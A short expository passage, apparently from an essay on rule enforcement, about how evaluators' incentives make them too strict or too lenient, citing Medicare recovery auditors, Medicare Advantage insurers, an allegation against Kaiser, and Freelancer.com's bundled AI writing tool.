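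### Who wants to enforce the rules

An insurer that lowers a doctor's bill keeps the difference, which gives it a reason to be too strict. Medicare's recovery auditors have a similar incentive, since they earn a commission on what they reclaim. In 2011, 57% of their manual reviews found no error, so hospitals had to produce many records unnecessarily.

Other evaluators have a reason to be too lenient. A Medicare Advantage insurer judges the claims doctors send it, but it also submits their diagnoses to CMS, and questioning a doubtful diagnosis may lower its own payment. It therefore has very little reason to police lucrative codes, though it has good reason to police expensive treatments. The government alleges that Kaiser ignored its own compliance office's findings of improper additions to patients' records.

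The owner of a marketplace may not mind gaming either, if it is the customers who are harmed by it. Freelancer.com, for example, included its AI writing tool in its more expensive memberships, although employers could no longer rely on the proposals they received.
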